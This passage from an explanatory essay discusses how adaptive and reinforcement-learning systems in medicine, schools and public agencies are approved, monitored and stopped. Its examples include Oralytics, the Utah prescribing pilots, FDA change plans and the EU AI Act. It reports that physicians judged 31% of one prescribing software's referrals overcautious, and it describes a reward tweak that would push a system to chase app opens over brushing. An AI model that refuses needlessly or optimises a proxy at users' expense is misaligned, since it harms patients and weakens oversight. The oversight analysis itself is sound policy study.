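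Freezing the policy at the end of a trial doesn't fully solve this problem. Because Oralytics updated its model every week, only the last participants received its final policy, and only for their last few days. A team that froze that policy would be deploying one that had barely been tested on its own. The trial tested the algorithm, its limits, its fallbacks and its weekly updates together, with people like those who took part.

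For treatment and teaching, updating in batches seems safer than either extreme. The team keeps the current policy fixed while collecting data, including data from some random choices. It then gives a proposed new version to a random share of users, compares it with the old one on outcomes the reward leaves out, and keeps the old version as a fallback. Gazi and colleagues recommend a similar cycle for redesigning the algorithm between deployments. This adapts more slowly than continuous learning, but people have used each version before it becomes the standard. For low-risk choices such as the timing of a brushing reminder, the system could reasonably keep learning every week within the limits the trial tested, as long as some users stay on a fixed policy for comparison.

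## Who approves, monitors and stops these systems

Oralytics got a new policy every Sunday without anyone approving each one. The team had set the rules for these updates in advance: the reward, the prompts the app could send, the limits on their probability, and the fallbacks. Approval of a learning system has to cover versions that don't exist yet, whereas a regulator can test a drug once because every later pill is the same.

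It should therefore settle who may change the reward. Suppose the dental team noticed that people were opening the app less often and added a small bonus to the reward for each opening. Hardly any code would change, but the system would start favouring prompts that get people to open the app, whether or not they brush. Gilbert and colleagues point out that specifying a reward often amounts to a public policy decision, which is a good reason not to leave it to the developer alone.

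A weekly update can reasonably go ahead without new approval if it stays within limits tested in a trial. Changes that go beyond what the trial tested should need approval, such as a new kind of message, a higher limit on the number of messages, or a move from adults to teenagers. Someone with no stake in the result should see the data on harm, including harm that the reward doesn't measure. Someone also needs the authority to switch the system off, though that authority is of little use unless a fallback is ready.

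### Ethics boards and monitoring committees

US universities and hospitals have institutional review boards, committees that approve research on people before it starts. Under the Common Rule, the regulation that covers most federally funded research, researchers can't change an approved study without the board's agreement, except to remove an immediate hazard. If the approved plan describes the learning algorithm, the algorithm's weekly updates don't count as changes to the study, but giving it a new reward does. The board can also suspend or end its approval.

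The Common Rule defines research as work designed to contribute to general knowledge, so a company that experiments on users to improve its own product usually falls outside it. Gilbert and colleagues consider experiments on people implicit in any use of reinforcement learning, and they complain that technology companies escape the ethical standards for such experiments. In one of their examples, a 2012 experiment, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between them. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the study, but the university's review board decided that the study did not need its review because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

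Under the rule, boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A board reviewing a trial of a new rent subsidy with a hundred tenants would therefore consider the risks to those tenants, but not whether the subsidy would push up rents across the city.

A *data-monitoring committee*, usually made up of clinicians and statisticians from outside the team, reviews the results for each group during a trial and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. The sponsor normally makes the final decision. US regulations require such a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot consent, but funders often require one for large or risky trials.

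A learning system makes the committee's job harder because a running average can hide a bad update. If 1% of users quit in each of the first eight weeks and 4% quit in the ninth, after an update, the average is only 1.3% a week. The committee should therefore see harm broken down by policy version as well as by group. The system's behaviour can also reveal results that the team is not supposed to see. If the probability of a prompt has risen to its upper limit for most users, anyone watching the dashboard can guess that prompts seem to be working. But somebody has to watch those probabilities to catch faults, so a trial may need separate staff to do it.

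### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A maker normally has to apply again before making significant changes to it. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker submits the plan with the original application, and later changes that follow it need no new application. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

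In the plan, the maker describes the specific changes it intends to make. It explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, including the results a version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might interact. A plan for an insulin controller could allow the maker to retrain the part that predicts blood sugar, provided that the new version predicts at least as well as the old one on data from patients who were not in its training data. The plan could not allow changes that give the controller a different intended use.

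Such plans work best when stored data can show whether the new version is better. A program that looks for tumours on scans can be tested on thousands of old scans with known diagnoses, because the program does not change the scans. A treatment policy changes what happens to the patient, so a test on old records has all the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation, and a test in a simulator depends on the simulator's accuracy. A plan for a treatment policy would be more convincing if it also specified how many patients would get each new version first and what result would make the maker withdraw it.

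Many of the systems described so far need no such plan. Some software that advises doctors is exempt from device regulation if the doctor can independently check the reasons for its advice. The FDA also does not regulate low-risk wellness products, and these would usually include an app that only encourages people to walk.

### Schools and public agencies have less

Much of the research on tutoring software can avoid full ethics review because the Common Rule exempts studies of normal educational practices in ordinary schools if they are unlikely to harm pupils' learning. The exemption is sensible for a comparison of two textbooks, but the risk to learning is harder to judge when a reinforcement learning policy will change during the study, because nobody knows in advance what it will have pupils do.

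Once the study is over, schools have no equivalent of the FDA, so a US school district can buy an adaptive tutor without any regulator having checked that pupils learn from it. Privacy law restricts what happens to pupils' records, but nobody has to check whether pupils still remember what they mastered months earlier. A district could fill part of this gap with a committee of teachers, parents and a statistician that reviews results for each group of pupils every term and can return classes to the old lessons.

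Public benefit programmes have their own exemption, which lets federal agencies study changes to benefits or services without a board's review, although they must publish a list of such studies. When a US agency adopts a new rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider the public's comments. This works for a written eligibility threshold, because people can read it and object. If an algorithm revises the threshold every month, comments on the first version would be of little use in judging the tenth. The agency would need to consult people on the goal, the limits and the procedure for making changes.

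### Loosening review in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI service. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which software prescribes acne treatments. Published accounts do not describe the software as reinforcement learning, but the pilot is a rare example of human oversight that loosens on a set schedule.

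In a Utah pilot, software prescribes treatments for adults with mild to moderate acne. Patients answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces, and the software analyses the images and chooses a treatment. Patients then report their progress every week (KSL, *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases.

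For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For roughly the next 500, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. The table gives the chance that the first 100 or the first 600 patients include at least one who is harmed, for different rates of harm.

| Frequency of the harm | First 100 patients | First 600 patients |
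|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 patient in 200 | 39% | 95% |
| 1 patient in 1,000 | 10% | 45% |

At the first stage, a physician can catch errors that are visible in the photographs and answers, such as a rash that is not acne or a cream that is unsuitable in pregnancy. Because nothing has been dispensed yet, the physician can also prevent the harm. But the physician will probably miss anything the photographs don't show.

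In the second stage, a physician may find the same errors after the patient has begun treatment. For an acne cream, a day's delay will usually mean irritated skin at worst, so the risk seems acceptable. The weekly reports can reveal side effects and treatments that don't work, but only among patients who keep replying, and someone whose face is burning may cancel the $4.99 subscription instead.

The third stage catches sudden, widespread faults more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the software issues 200 prescriptions a week and the physician checks 20. If an update makes a fifth of them wrong, the sample will almost certainly include an error, but up to 40 patients will have been affected by then. If only one prescription a week is wrong, the physician has a 35% chance of seeing none of the errors in ten weeks.

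All three stages would miss some harms. A skin cancer that both the software and the physician overlooked might be found a year later at another clinic. If the approved treatments include antibiotic creams, wider use could encourage resistant bacteria, which reviewing individual prescriptions wouldn't reveal. The reviews also don't compare these patients with similar people who saw a dermatologist, so they can't show whether patients' skin improved more or less than it would have otherwise.

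### What agreement with physicians measures

In an older Utah pilot, software from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. In the first phase, a physician reviews every request. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

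Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend about 720 renewals, and physicians would hesitate over 65 of them. It would also refer about 87 patients unnecessarily. Without review, those 65 renewals would go through without the extra check. Most would probably cause no harm, but these figures can't show how many, because nobody let those renewals go through.

In another Utah pilot, the state's Department of Commerce requires a company called Legion to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, before moving to monthly samples. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test and almost no chance of passing the second. Targets like these make it harder to relax oversight simply because time has passed.

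Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall well short of the 98% target, although the two pilots may count agreement differently. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another. If two careful doctors agree on 91% of renewals, a 98% target measures how closely the software copies its particular reviewers. A better test would follow patients and record bad reactions, missed doses and hospital visits.

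### Who could stop the Utah pilots

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic pilot only after its launch, and recommended suspending it immediately. The state refused the next day. Its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), argues that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. It describes the board as advisory and says the AI office retains "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if the pilot misses its safety benchmarks.

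The office that grants permission can also withdraw it. The department says it has no financial interest in the outcome, but an office that has publicly launched a programme may still be reluctant to declare it a failure. A data-monitoring committee has less power than this office but is more independent. The state has since brought in more outsiders by starting a third-party evaluation, and KSL reports that members of the licensing board helped to develop the acne pilot. The state has also taken one drug off Doctronic's list.

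The office depends heavily on companies for data. Nolla's monthly reports cover the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded two monthly reports and no serious safety incidents reported by the company or the public. It also noted no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most outcomes would be measured in later phases. By then, physicians will be reviewing fewer decisions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

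The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow its approved proposal for the acne pilot, and every party must sign any amendment. That clause alone would not require approval for a retrained model that still fits the proposal's wording. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm, which gives it a reason to look for problems that the monthly reports don't cover.

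Federal oversight is uncertain. A state can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that the FDA declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot because it considered the issue outside its purview.

### The EU's AI Act

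The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes certain uses of AI in education, public services and medicine as high-risk. In education, these include deciding who is admitted and evaluating what pupils have learned, even when the evaluation is used to steer their learning, so the category probably includes many adaptive tutors. In public services, they include deciding who is eligible for benefits or health care. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device.

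Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it. If a system keeps learning, its provider must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later training data. Changes the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they need no new assessment. This rule resembles the FDA's change plans and has the same weakness if the provider can test an update only in a simulator.

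These duties were to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the duties apply, a school can use an adaptive tutor whose provider has not met them.

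The Act also regulates tests of the listed high-risk uses on people before a system goes on the market. As adopted, the rules require the provider to submit a test plan to the national authority. In most countries, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days. The test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to another six. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

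That last condition is easy to meet for a benefits decision that a caseworker can correct, but harder for teaching, because a pupil cannot get back a wasted term. The six-month limit also makes it hard to measure whether learning lasts into the next school year, unless the team follows pupils after the test ends.

The list of high-risk uses mostly covers decisions about individuals, such as whether a particular family gets a housing benefit. It does not seem to cover a system that recommends the benefit's level for the whole country, although that system could affect far more people. Parliaments and courts can hold governments to account for such choices, but they have no routine way to inspect the simulator behind a recommendation.

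### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues propose Reward Reports, which track what a learning system is optimized for. Designers would record what feedback the system uses, which measures of success they considered, and why they chose its states, actions and rewards. Each report would also state when it should be revised, such as when the system's performance or surroundings change. Gilbert and colleagues want these reports to become part of outside oversight wherever safety is critical, so that auditors can examine a design and people can challenge it in court.

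A follow-up paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), explains why existing documents are not enough. Model cards, which summarise how a trained model performs, describe one version at a time. A series of them would not show why the designers chose an objective, what they expected it to do, or what evidence would change their minds.

For Oralytics, a Reward Report might record that experts chose the thresholds for the penalty on frequent prompts because there were no data on how people tire of messages. It might also record that the reward does not account for people who delete the app, and commit the team to reviewing the reward if more than one user in ten deletes it. The team's published papers already contain much of this information. The report would put it in one place and state assumptions in a form an ethics board could check.

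The follow-up paper includes example reports on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, and invites contributions to a public collection. None of these systems treats patients or teaches pupils. No regulator appears to require Reward Reports, and examples written by researchers do not show that companies would keep their reports up to date or disclose an embarrassing reward. A regulator could make the reports more useful by requiring approval for any change to the recorded reward.

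### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Much of this oversight assumes that a person will notice when the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

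Reviewers also tire of warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of alerts, depending on the study. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so dismissing them was often reasonable, but a doctor who has dismissed many trivial alerts may not read the next one carefully.

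A low rate of disagreement is therefore hard to interpret. If physicians reject 1% of prescriptions, it may be that 1% are wrong and they catch them all, or that 4% are wrong and they catch a quarter. A team can distinguish these cases by planting errors, as in the advice stage of a field trial. If reviewers catch 10 of 40 planted errors, and real errors are about as hard to spot, the total number of real errors is about four times the number they find.

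Another remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the machine's choice. This takes longer, but a team could do it for a random tenth of cases and compare the results. Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of recommended renewals, so they were not approving everything automatically, but it is unknown how many they should have questioned.

### Consent and the cost of waiting

A patient can decline to use an acne app, but nobody can opt out of a tax rate or a lockdown, and a pupil can hardly decline the program that the rest of the class uses. US ethics boards can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without a waiver, and people's rights are not harmed. A trial that changes a family's income may not meet the minimal-risk condition.

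A vote by an elected council could substitute for individual consent if it came with public notice, a way to appeal and an end date. People would have less control, but governments already change rules for everyone without asking each person, and usually without measuring the result. A trial that randomises districts at least shows whether the change helped. The council should set the goal and the limits itself, and vote again if either changes, so that it knows what it is approving.

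The strongest argument against this caution is that people go without something useful while they wait. In the Swiss trial of refugee matching, the algorithm raised third-year employment by 4.6 percentage points. If the effect is the same elsewhere, about 46 fewer refugees will be working in their third year for every 1,000 placed without the algorithm during a delay. Utah officials cite long waits and a shortage of health workers as reasons to try AI.

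But the benefit is known only because the Swiss authority ran a trial, which also found no clear gain in months employed for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021. Where places are limited anyway, randomising who goes first can produce evidence without making the group as a whole wait longer. How much delay is justified for checking also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A patient can stop using a bad acne cream, but a wrong dose in septic shock may kill within hours.

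Some delay adds no safety because it comes from a shortage of reviewers. Utah's AI office has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals for healthcare pilots.
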